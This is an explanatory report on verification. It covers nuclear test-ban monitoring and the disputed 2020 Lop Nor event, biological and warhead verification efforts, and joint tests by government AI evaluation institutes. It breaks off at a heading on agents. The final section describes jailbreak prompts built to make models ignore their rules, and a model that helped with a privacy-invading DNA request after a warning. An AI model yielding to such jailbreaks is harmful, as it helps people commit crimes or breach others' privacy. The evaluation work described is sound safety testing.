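In 2013, eight of the 44 states whose ratification is required had still not ratified the treaty: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Egypt, Iran, Israel and North Korea. Russia, which had ratified in 2000, became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Stone, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*). It remains a signatory, like the United States and China. By February 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, according to Floyd (2026), the head of the CTBTO's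 secretariat.

Russia also restricted sending seismic waveforms abroad in 2020, 34 years after the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to exchanging them. Foreign seismologists most need recordings from nearby stations when events are small.

### What counts as zero

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in IPPNW's *30 years later*, 2026), but it does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States favours a "zero-yield" reading, under which no experiment may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez argue in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the lack of an agreed definition makes it hard to say whether anyone has cheated. Liang writes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) that the negotiating parties all understood the ban as zero-yield. Both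 can be right, since governments may share an understanding without writing it into the treaty.

In a chain reaction, atoms that split release neutrons, which split more atoms. If 100 splittings lead to 90 more, those to 81, and so on, the reaction dies out after about 1,000 in total, and physicists call the material subcritical. If 100 splittings lead to 110 and then to 121, the material is supercritical, and the reaction grows until the material blows itself apart. A subcritical experiment therefore still releases a little nuclear energy, and "zero yield" in practice means that the reaction must not grow.

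*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the subcritical experiments that the United States carries out in tunnels in Nevada, where it explodes small amounts of plutonium. Hydronuclear tests go just past the subcritical threshold, so the nuclear reaction grows but yields less energy than the chemical explosive that triggers it. Some definitions cap the nuclear yield at the equivalent of about 1.8 kilograms of TNT, the amount the United States wanted to exempt in 1995.

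No seismic network can verify compliance with that limit. The CTBTO puts the IMS's detection capability at about 500 tonnes, nearly 280,000 times 1.8 kilograms. Even a seismometer just outside the tunnel would not help much, because the chemical explosive supplies most of the energy in both a hydronuclear test and a permitted subcritical one.

The United States has accused Russia of conducting tests of this kind. In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests, and the State Department's annual compliance reports have continued to say that Russia is not keeping to its moratorium. Russia denies it. The podcast listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* noted in 2019 that only part of the US intelligence community might hold the American view. If the tests are as small as alleged, the lack of IMS detections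 is not evidence for either side. To check the accusation, outsiders would need instruments at the tunnel or access to the secret information behind it.

How much this gap matters depends on what such tests are good for. According to Liang's summary of the 2012 committee's findings, a hydronuclear test can help with safety, some problems in weapon-design codes, and certain simple fission weapons. Tests of up to 100 tons could also help a country develop low-yield weapons, and tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could let it work on better implosion designs and try out compact warheads. The range from 100 to 500 tons is therefore the most worrying, since such tests have clear military uses and the CTBTO does not promise to identify them everywhere. In some regions, such as around Novaya Zemlya, the network's threshold is considerably lower than 500 tons.

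### The accusation against China

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Department of Energy runs American nuclear tests, however, and Trump did not explain what kind of test he meant. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, responded by proposing preparations for tests and said that Novaya Zemlya could host them at short notice (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*).

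On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno explained "equal basis" to the CD, where the GSE had once presented its reports. He said that it referred to Russian and Chinese tests that had produced a nuclear yield (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He accused China of carrying out such tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of using decoupling to hide them. He also said that China was preparing for tests of hundreds of tons, but did not give the yield of the 2020 test. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump was prepared to resume testing.

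This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out "tests or experiments" related to nuclear weapons in 2018. China called the new accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

The CTBTO answered the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

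On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC. He placed the event at China's Lop Nor test site, about 720 kilometres from the station, and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The station was probably Makanchi, which had become a primary station in the negotiators' exchange of 1996. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence.

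Floyd then confirmed that the IMS had detected two very small events at about that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and he said their cause could not be assessed with confidence from these data alone. Osugi finds it odd that the CTBTO mentioned them only after 11 days. It probably did so because it now had an exact time to answer questions about. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerned only events that looked like a nuclear test and the second concerned any event.

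An underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce a pair of events like this, as in North Korea in 2017, but so can two small earthquakes. The CTBTO located the two events about 59 kilometres apart, whereas a collapse would happen where the explosion did. Osugi also puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. But the positions are rough, because the signals were weak and a 3-degree error in direction shifts a position by 38 kilometres at the station's distance.

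### What independent analysts found

NORSAR also found the signal in the same station's recordings. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which fits an explosion. But earthquakes sometimes also look like this, especially when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, told Brumfiel that he could not confirm or deny a nuclear test.

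Earthquakes are much easier to tell from nuclear tests when there is more data. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event near the site produced signals more than 100 times as strong as those from the smaller event. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings from several places in central Asia and found that the event resembled past earthquakes there more than past nuclear tests.

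Analysts can lower the detection threshold about tenfold by using old recordings as templates. A computer slides the waveform of a past event along the new data and looks for the same shape. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) applied this method to three days of IMS data from June 2020, using 76 past events. He found 30 events in an area slightly larger than France, 12 of them on 22 June. The standard reviewed bulletin had listed only one, a magnitude 3.9 event that occurred about 80 minutes after the alleged test and was too strong to be it.

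Twenty of the 30 took place between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests mining and other industrial work. Kitov does not single out the 09:18 event, and no analyst has reviewed his automatic results. If most of the 30 are real, small events are common enough in this region that one more is not suspicious in itself. The method is also weaker for tests far from any previous explosion, because at regional distances the waveforms match only if the two events are within several kilometres of each other.

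Rodgers and Bermudez saw no significant change between satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020, but two images of one part of a large site can't rule out a test. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published on the day of Yeaw's talk, notes that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation.

The public evidence is therefore consistent with an explosion but does not establish that one occurred, let alone a nuclear one. American officials may have better evidence that they have kept secret. However, American officials were also confident in the 1980s when they accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, and much of that case relied on a faulty comparison between two kinds of rock.

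### Whether anyone could hide a test

The estimated size of the alleged test depends on how much its cavity weakened the signal. Without a cavity, the relation for small explosions in hard rock gives about 20 tons for magnitude 2.75. In this relation the signal is proportional to the yield, so if a cavity weakened the signal tenfold, the test would have been ten times as large.

| Setting | Signal weakened by | Yield for magnitude 2.75 |
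|---|---|---|
| Close contact with hard rock | – | 20 tons |
| Long cavity like a tunnel | 5–10 times | 100–200 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 times | 400–800 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 1,400 tons |

The factors for tunnels come from chemical explosions that Kitov cites, and Liang reports the factors for hard rock from the 2012 committee. All the yields are rough, because an error of 0.3 in the magnitude doubles or halves them. Osugi reports that NORSAR's estimate for an explosion without a cavity was lower, at 3 to 15 tonnes. Using that estimate would reduce the other yields in proportion.

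The rock at Lop Nor is therefore important, and the sources disagree about it. Rodgers and Bermudez call the site well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang writes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. Liang's point is more relevant because a salt lake bed does not provide salt thick and deep enough for a hidden chamber.

The chamber is easier to dig for a small test than for a large one. Kitov estimates that a 1-kiloton test needs a chamber with a radius of about 20 metres, slightly less than the figure given earlier for salt. Digging a sphere that size means removing some 87,000 tonnes of rock. At the same depth, the volume is proportional to the yield, so a 100-ton test needs a radius of only about 9 metres, and some 9,000 tonnes of rock must be removed. Removing that much might not attract attention at a working test site. Satellite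 images already show new tunnels and drilling rigs at Lop Nor, and China could be using them for permitted experiments.

Gas is harder to control. Kitov points out that gas from the explosion may seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, so radionuclide detectors could reveal a test that seismometers missed. Thick salt contains the gas much better and also muffles the explosion better, but a tester needs access to a salt deposit. In the Lop Nor case, nobody has announced finding radioactive traces. This is weak evidence against a test, because the IMS also found no gas from some much larger North Korean explosions.

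High-frequency waves might also expose a muffled test, but mainly to stations much closer than 720 kilometres.

A country hoping to stay just below the detection threshold also has to trust calculations that few experiments have checked. The cavity may muffle the explosion less than expected, and the device may also yield more. In 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C, which was supposed to have almost no yield, produced 500 tons and forced part of the Nevada site to evacuate.

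Still, a monitoring system can miss a test that its instruments have recorded. In 1979 the Soviet Union set off a small nuclear explosion in a mine. One seismic array detected it automatically, but the array's analyst left it out of the bulletin. Seismologists now have better ways to compare small events, and the 2012 committee considered hiding a test behind ordinary mine blasts less plausible than before. But a lower threshold gives analysts many more mine blasts and small earthquakes to sort through, and someone has to decide which to examine more closely.

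The United States is trying to fill some of the gaps in the data. On 30 September 2026 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn more about decoupled tests. According to NNSA (2026), the researchers added radioactive tracers and measured ground movement, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and gases. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that related experiments the agency ran between 2021 and 2023 may have helped American officials reinterpret the data from 2020, which would explain why their language became much firmer.

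The new results could improve the estimates in the table, but they will do less to settle the dispute if only the United States has them. China could reject them, as Albert Latter rejected the Soviet measurements from Kirgizia in 1960.

### Inspections and the exercise in Namibia

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked China to explain the event or requested an on-site inspection. Osugi adds that countries could announce in advance any chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more. Advance notice might have helped if the event was a mining blast. Such blasts produce weak signals for their size, so one of magnitude 2.75 would probably have used more than 600 tonnes of explosive.

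An inspection would have been harder to arrange than this suggests. One station could not have narrowed the event's location to the 1,000 square kilometres that inspectors may search. The United States would have needed satellite images or other information to choose the right area, and 30 votes in the Executive Council to approve the inspection. The inspectors would also have had to arrive before the xenon decayed.

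Rodgers and Bermudez propose steps that countries could take before the treaty enters into force. The five recognised nuclear powers could agree on a definition of a nuclear test, and the United States, Russia and China could visit one another's test sites. Visits would help with the very small tests that no distant station can detect, particularly if the visitors could bring instruments, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1988. As a fallback, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest allowing monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons. That would bring the legal limit close to what the IMS can check worldwide, but would also permit the tests between 100 and 500 tons that are most useful for designing weapons.

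New nuclear tests would probably also help China more than the United States. China has carried out 45 announced tests by the usual count, while the United States has carried out more than 1,000, so Chinese designers have more to learn from each new explosion. In September 2026 IPPNW, an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, still listed North Korea's 2017 explosion as the most recent test. Neither the American order of October 2025 nor the Russian response had led to an announced nuclear explosion.

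In November 2026 the CTBTO held another large practice inspection, this time in Namibia. *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), an interview with Floyd in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports about 250 participants from more than 60 countries. The organisers hid physical evidence of an imaginary test, without using any nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, another played the government under inspection, and others represented the countries that had requested it. Russian experts took part, although their government had withdrawn its ratification three years earlier.

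## Attempts to repeat the model for other weapons, 1991–2026

The GSE is a single case, and people remember it partly because a treaty followed. Governments have also asked technical experts to prepare ways to verify biological disarmament and the dismantling of nuclear warheads. Neither effort has produced a verification treaty. Comparing them with the GSE gives some idea of how much of its success other groups could repeat.

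### Biological weapons and the VEREX group

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but has no system for checking compliance. In 1991, after the Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, many members wanted to negotiate one. The United States thought that no international body could verify the convention, and would agree only to a technical study. In September, three months after the GSE finished its second global test, the convention's review conference set up a group of government experts known as VEREX. As with the GSE, a reluctant government could join without conceding anything.

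The mandate, which VEREX's *Report* (1993) reprints, gave the experts until about the end of 1993. They had to look for measures that could determine whether a country was making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that had no peaceful justification. The mandate also named the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who later headed the CTBTO's secretariat.

The experts met four times, for two weeks each time. At the first session, delegations listed 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, comparing governments' declarations and watching sites by satellite. Others required access to a site, such as interviewing staff, taking samples or leaving instruments in place. The group judged each measure by the quality of the information it would provide, its cost, the risk to commercial secrets, and whether it could distinguish banned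 from permitted work. There are about two million ways to combine 21 measures, so the group examined only five combinations as examples.

VEREX agreed by consensus that no single measure could show whether a country was breaking the convention. It also agreed that some measures would strengthen the convention and that some worked better in combination. Many of the measures would need an agreed list of agents and quantities, which the experts found difficult to draw up.

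These conclusions contain no estimate of how likely inspectors would be to find a hidden weapons programme. The GSE could say roughly how small an event its network detected in a given region, because it had run the network and compared the results with other catalogues. VEREX had results from two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This was encouraging, but two plants were too small a sample to show much about a whole industry.

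### The protocol talks and their collapse

The convention's members met in September 1994 to consider the report. According to the BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), this was their first opportunity to combine it with political considerations. They set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the group's work on definitions, confidence-building measures, compliance and cooperation in peaceful biology. Borrie and Lennane had been diplomats at the talks.

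Some negotiators hoped to finish by late 1996, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. The talks were still going in 2001, in their 24th session. The last version of the draft had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. The test-ban treaty's draft had more than a thousand pairs at the end of 1994 and was finished 20 months later, so the brackets alone did not make failure certain.

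Tóth, who also chaired these talks, offered a compromise text in 2001. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that in July over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported it as the basis for a decision. This support was probably weaker than it looked, because in May seven states, including China and Iran, had asked to keep negotiating from the bracketed draft.

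On 25 July the United States rejected the compromise, saying that the approach could not achieve the group's aims. Mahley, the chief American delegate, promised in his *Statement by the United States to the Ad Hoc Group* (2001) to look for other ideas over the following months. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August. Rissanen reports in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (2001) that the delegates could not even agree on a final report.

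The technical study had settled very little. Edward Lacey led the American delegation to VEREX (FAS, 1993) and so took part in its consensus that some measures would strengthen the convention. In July 2001 he told Congress that the convention was "inherently difficult to verify", especially for an international organisation (International Information Programs, *Testimony of Dr. Edward J. Lacey*, 2001). The two positions are compatible because VEREX's findings were so general that a government could accept them and still reject any particular system.

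More research might have made the findings more precise, but the convention is hard to verify because what it bans depends on purpose. It bans everything relevant to biological weapons unless the owner has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A country may keep a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine, and the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Explosions and earthquakes produce different seismic waves regardless of intent, but an inspector who finds a fermenter has to judge how its owner intends to use it.

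The US government and American drug and biotechnology companies also opposed inspections. The government wanted to protect information about its defences against biological weapons, and the companies feared the theft of trade secrets. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, who worked on the UN inspections in Iraq. He thought chemical companies had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly out of "historical guilt", which biological companies did not feel. Other major powers shared some of the American concerns.

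Participants at a 2018 conference on disarmament verification blamed the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which they thought covered too many subjects at a time when verification was not a political priority (conference report, *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament*, 2018). Their explanation is plausible, but a narrower mandate might never have won consensus, because many countries wanted cooperation in return for inspections.

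### The current working group

Verification returned to the convention's agenda only in 2022, when its members set up a working group on seven topics. A year later, many members still seemed to be in the "early stages of conceptual thinking" about verification, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2024).

By February 2026 they had agreed that the review conference in 2027 should create another group, to discuss compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States wanted this group to consider only the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy existing stocks, but many others wanted it to cover more of the convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American non-profit organisation, also reports a deep disagreement about exports. Some countries want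 easier access to biological materials and technology, and others want to keep the right to refuse to export them.

By late August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, but the talks may be further from success than this suggests. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the first day of the August session, delegations objected to several paragraphs they had already accepted informally. No country is committed to any paragraph unless every country accepts the whole report.

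The group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the delegates agree, a group will take up verification again, 34 years after VEREX finished.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear disarmament presents a different problem. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, but they can't see governments dismantle warheads indoors. Inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead, then track it until workers have dismantled it. The host can't let them see how the warhead works, because the design is secret and the NPT restricts what a nuclear-armed state may reveal to others.

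In 2006 VERTIC, the British organisation that had located the Chinese test of 1993, brought together officials from Britain and Norway to discuss this. Research centres from the two countries started work on their project, the UK-Norway Initiative, in 2007. VERTIC's *Science* describes it as the first formal technical exchange on disarmament verification between a country with nuclear weapons and one without.

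The partners built a device called an information barrier. An ordinary radiation detector placed beside the container would record the energies of the gamma rays coming from it. This spectrum shows which radioactive materials are inside, and a specialist might also use it to work out how much material there is and how it is arranged. An information barrier keeps the spectrum inside closed electronics and shows inspectors only whether the object meets a criterion both sides have accepted, for example that the container holds plutonium suitable for weapons.

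The host worries that such a device secretly stores the spectrum, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to pass any object. The British and Norwegian teams therefore decided that both sides should develop the device together, use parts that anyone can buy, and keep computation to a minimum. These choices make it easier for each side to check that the device does only what it should.

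Even a genuine result would not prove that the object is a warhead, because a plain lump of the same plutonium could also pass the test. Inspectors would also need tags and seals to show that the object came from a deployed weapon and that nobody had swapped it on the way to the dismantling hall.

The partners practised these procedures in an exercise in Norway in 2009. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed state and Britons the inspectors, and used a radioactive cobalt source in place of a weapon. This let both teams test, without handling real secrets, how a host could admit inspectors to a sensitive building.

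VERTIC concluded that verifying dismantlement is technically feasible despite several practical problems, but it had helped to start the project it was assessing. Because Britain and Norway are allies, the exercise gave little evidence of whether rivals would trust the same equipment. From 2012 to 2015, VERTIC ran another project with 58 researchers on a possible role for the IAEA in verifying disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons largely supported the idea, while nuclear-armed states were silent or publicly opposed.

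### Groups for disarmament verification

In 2014 the United States and NTI founded a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which more than 25 countries joined. In 2019 Germany and France ran an exercise for the partnership at Jülich in Germany. Inspectors followed a mock warhead through dismantlement and checked that nobody diverted the nuclear material.

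The UN General Assembly had meanwhile voted, by 175 to none, for a group of governmental experts on verification. The group would have 25 experts and meet for three five-day sessions in 2018 and 2019 (VERTIC, 2017), a total of 15 working days, whereas the GSE met for about 20 working days every year. Participants at the 2018 conference suggested that the UN group's greatest success might be that it was meeting at all. In December 2019 the General Assembly asked for a second group, again for a fixed term.

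In *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), VERTIC proposed a longer-lasting body modelled on the GSE, to start in the early 2020s. It consulted 33 researchers, diplomats and officials from 11 countries at workshops in Vienna and Pretoria. The participants wanted the General Assembly to issue the mandate so that countries outside the NPT could take part on equal terms. Scientists from nuclear-armed and other states would form the core of the group, and the mandate's wording would have to suit both governments that wanted immediate abolition and those that preferred gradual steps.

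The participants did not define what the group would verify. It could study dismantlement, the disposal of nuclear material, or accounting for that material. VERTIC acknowledged that this task was much broader than the GSE's and involved more sensitive objects. It presented the results of its consultations at the UN that October (VERTIC, 2017).

The existing groups also overlap. In *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, Woo and Hoell found little coordination among the UK-Norway work, the International Partnership and the UN experts, although some people belonged to more than one. A standing group could have reduced the duplication, but it would not have made nuclear-armed states more willing to admit inspectors.

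### Which conditions mattered

Dahlman, who chaired the GSE for 13 years, credits its success to several conditions. The CD gave it a formal mandate, which linked it to a political body. The mandate was long, and the experts chose their own leaders, whereas international bodies normally rotate the chair. National institutions put people and money into stations and tests. VERTIC's 2017 paper gives much the same reasons but takes them partly from Dahlman, so it is not independent support.

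A political mandate was clearly not enough, since VEREX and the UN experts had one and produced only reports. Britain and Norway built and tested equipment without one. A mandate probably matters more for turning technical results into a treaty, because the GSE reported to the same forum that later negotiated the ban. Dahlman observed in 2013 that nuclear disarmament had no such forum, and proposed an open network of scientists that could start without one.

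The experts' right to choose their own leaders seems to matter least. Governments picked Tóth, who chaired VEREX and then the protocol talks until 2001. The biological talks had the same chairman for more than nine years, about as much continuity as the GSE had, but they still failed.

The evidence for long terms is better. The GSE continued after the three-way test-ban talks ended in 1980, so it had a design and experienced people ready when governments changed their minds. The BWC had no comparable group after 2001, and many member states had to start again from basic concepts. But long talks can still end without agreement, as the protocol talks did after six and a half years.

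The evidence is strongest for the importance of committed national institutions. The GSE depended on them for its tests. Britain and Norway also relied on them to make progress on verifying warheads, and VERTIC notes that the work took a lot of money and people. At the 2018 conference, participants said that the biological weapons talks had lacked the resources for enough practice inspections.

These comparisons involve only a few groups, and it may be too early to judge some of them. An observer could have called the GSE a failure in 1993, when it had worked for 17 years and there was still no test-ban treaty. The UK-Norway work began 19 years ago, a similar length of time.

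Preparing a monitoring system that governments can use therefore seems to require a long-lived group and institutions willing to run tests. These were easier to obtain in seismology than elsewhere, because seismologists already had observatories, university departments and a habit of exchanging data from studying earthquakes for other reasons. The GSE could also practise on dozens of earthquakes a day and check its results against other catalogues. Disease outbreaks might give biologists some similar practice in telling natural events from attacks, but they would help much less with monitoring the BWC's ban on developing and storing weapons, because a hidden stockpile need not make anyone ill.

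Seismologists could also settle disagreements by exchanging the original recordings. The Soviet Union resisted this for years, but waveforms do not reveal how to build a bomb. Warhead inspectors cannot have the equivalent data because the full measurements might reveal the warhead's design. They have to trust a device that conceals those measurements, and more practice or funding would not let them check its results as freely as seismologists can check each other's readings.

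## Government AI evaluators and their joint tests, 2023–2026

Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, the programs behind chatbots and other tools that write text and computer code. Their main method is the evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. A model's score also depends on the software and instructions used with it, so two institutes can test the same model and get different results.

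Suppose one task is a school arithmetic problem whose answer is 42. The testers' software puts the problem into a prompt, the text the model receives, perhaps with a few solved examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words, until it finishes or reaches a limit the testers set. A program then searches the reply for the final answer and compares it with 42. If the limit cuts off the last line, or the model writes "forty-two" when the program looks only for digits, the program marks the answer wrong even though the model solved the problem.

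Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a person or a second model, known as a judge, has to mark the reply. The headline score is usually the percentage of tasks the tested model passes.

### The institutes and their network

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. The British institute, a directorate of the government's science department, is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

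Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November that year, institutes and government offices from ten members met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described themselves as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

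The network divided its work into three tracks: AI-generated content, testing AI systems, and risk assessment. The Korea AI Safety Institute notes that, after a change of government in Washington, the network had no settled leadership from the February 2025 Paris summit until July. The joint tests continued in the meantime.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents these changes as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. The members' stated purpose shifted from minimising harm in 2024 to helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence in their 2026 guidance. Their work changed less, since joint work on testing methods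 was central from the start.

The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. Germany is not a member and decided only in June to set up an institute, as *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes. India, which hosted the AI summit of February 2026, is also outside the network.

China is the most important country missing from the network, because its companies make many of the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It signed the Bletchley summit's declaration, and Chinese and American officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. In February 2025 Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. No Chinese body took part in the network's joint tests, even when the members tested models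 in Mandarin.

The members can nevertheless test Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone. The AI Security Institute did so with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The members do not learn from such tests how Chinese evaluators work or what those evaluators have found.

### The first joint exercise, 2024

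The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, just before the San Francisco meeting. Like the GSE's first global test in 1984, it was meant to try out procedures. The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and met weekly to compare their work, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

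They chose three public sets of questions, knowing that at least two were probably too easy to separate the best models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the text, to check whether the model makes one up. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result (%) | GSM8K, final result (%) | SQuAD2.0 score |
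|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had given the model the same eight solved examples. The three teams exchanged their code and the model's full replies, and found that they had set different token limits and extracted the answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2 per cent.

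The three teams deliberately tested the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0. The American team told it to reason before answering and spent time refining detailed instructions. The British team gave it only basic instructions, and the Singaporean team gave it basic instructions and four solved examples. Each score is therefore correct for its own set-up. The American score is the best guide to what the model can do with help, and the British score is closer to what a user who just types in a question would get.

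Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of this gap may come from the test, because its solved examples were all in English.

### How large a difference needs explaining

Two scores will usually differ a little by chance, so evaluators first have to decide whether a gap is large enough to investigate. Suppose that two institutes test the same model on 100 independent tasks each, drawn from the same large pool. The model passes 30 per cent at one institute and 45 per cent at the other. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one draw of tasks to another, is

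√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percentage points. The gap of 15 points is 2.2 times as large. If the two set-ups were equivalent, chance would produce a gap of this size only about once in 40 comparisons, so the institutes should look for a difference in how they ran the test. They still know little about how much it matters, since the 95 per cent range for the true gap runs from about 2 to 28 points.

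Suppose they read the replies and find that the first institute's token limit cut off 12 of them. The institute reruns those tasks with a higher limit and the model passes 10 of them, which raises its score to 40 per cent. The remaining gap of 5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 7, so there is no longer good evidence that the set-ups differ.

With only 25 tasks each, the standard error would be 13.5 points and the original gap could easily be chance. Institutes can reduce the standard error by using the same 100 tasks. If the model passed 25 tasks at both institutes, 5 only at the first and 20 only at the second, the scores would again be 30 and 45 per cent, but the standard error would fall to 4.8 points, because neither institute could have drawn an easier set.

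The same reasoning applies to the pilot's final mathematics scores, where Britain and the United States still differed by 1.6 points. Their stated uncertainties imply a standard error of 0.8 for that difference, so it is about two standard errors. The real standard error is probably smaller because both teams used the same questions. The British team had chosen different solved examples, which may account for the remaining difference.

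### Ten languages, 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). All ten members of the network except the United States took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

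The full set had 699 prompts, mostly attempts to get help with violent crime, other crime, privacy breaches or copyright violations. The largest group was 251 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the main tests, a judge model marked the replies, and people from the institutes marked them again.

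On average, people found 85 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. Replies in English were usually somewhat safer than those in the other languages, but on privacy both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 and 14 points.

The exercise is more informative about marking than about the models. The judge disagreed with human markers on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. In these cases, the model had often begun with a warning and then helped anyway. One user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this reply, but the human marker did not.

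A low overall disagreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. Japan's institute examined 400 replies from each model to one set of Japanese prompts. For the second model, the judge and the human markers agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 95 per cent of cases. But the markers rejected only 30 replies, and the judge missed 19 of them. For the first model, it missed 40 of 81. The markers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

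Some prompts did not test the same thing in every country. Canada's markers noted that a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright protection in their country, where the copyright had expired. The members concluded that literal translation was not enough and that people still had to check the judge's work.

### Agents, 2025

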